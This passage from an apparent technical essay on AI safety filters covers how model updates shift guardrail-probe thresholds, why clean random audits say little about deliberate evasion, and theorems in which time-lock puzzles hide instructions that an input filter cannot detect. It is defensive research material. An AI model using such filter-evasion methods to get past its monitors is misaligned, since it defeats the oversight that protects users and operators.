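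Even a stable AUC isn't enough, because an update can shift the scores so that the old threshold flags too many or too few texts. Suppose the scores of harmless texts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the AUC stays the same because the order of the texts does, but the filter now flags about 15% of harmless texts.

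Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this problem in real updates. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold at least doubled or fell by at least half. One update raised it from 1.01% to 15.12%. Another made the probe much more lenient, raising its miss rate from 26% to 64%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so Duan's criteria would not have flagged any of the 18 comparisons.

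These failures can be easy to repair. Duan restored probes by mapping the new model's representations back onto the old ones, which needs no labels. Shire and Kim found that this often left the false-alarm rate wrong, but that resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts corrected it in all nine comparisons where they report the result. Harmless prompts can't be used to measure the new miss rate, so the operator should also keep a set of labelled violations and test the filter on both sets after every update.

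### What a clean result does not prove

If a random sample of unflagged text contains no violations, the auditor can put an upper limit on the misses in the traffic it came from. The limit doesn't apply to people who learn what the filter blocks and change how they write. A low miss rate on random samples is weak evidence about deliberate attempts to get past the filter, and vice versa. In a random sample, Redwood's filter let through roughly one injury in every 30,000 to 50,000 accepted continuations. But people needed an average of 22 minutes to write a text that an improved version missed, although this was at a more lenient threshold and while the team was still collecting training examples.

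Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no fast input filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings. It also assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long computation to solve. The model has enough time to solve such a puzzle and uncover an instruction hidden in it, but the filter does not.

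Another of their theorems covers output filters, including ones that run for longer than the model. It applies when it is very hard to judge whether an answer is harmful, as with a complex business plan that contains hidden discrimination.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct for the input theorem may behave in a contrived way, but say that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks. That is a good reason to distrust any guarantee that an external filter will catch everything. Still, the theorems don't show how often a filter fails on ordinary text, and they have little to do with why it misses "numpty". They also don't rule out filters that read the model's internal representations, although a model update can break those filters.
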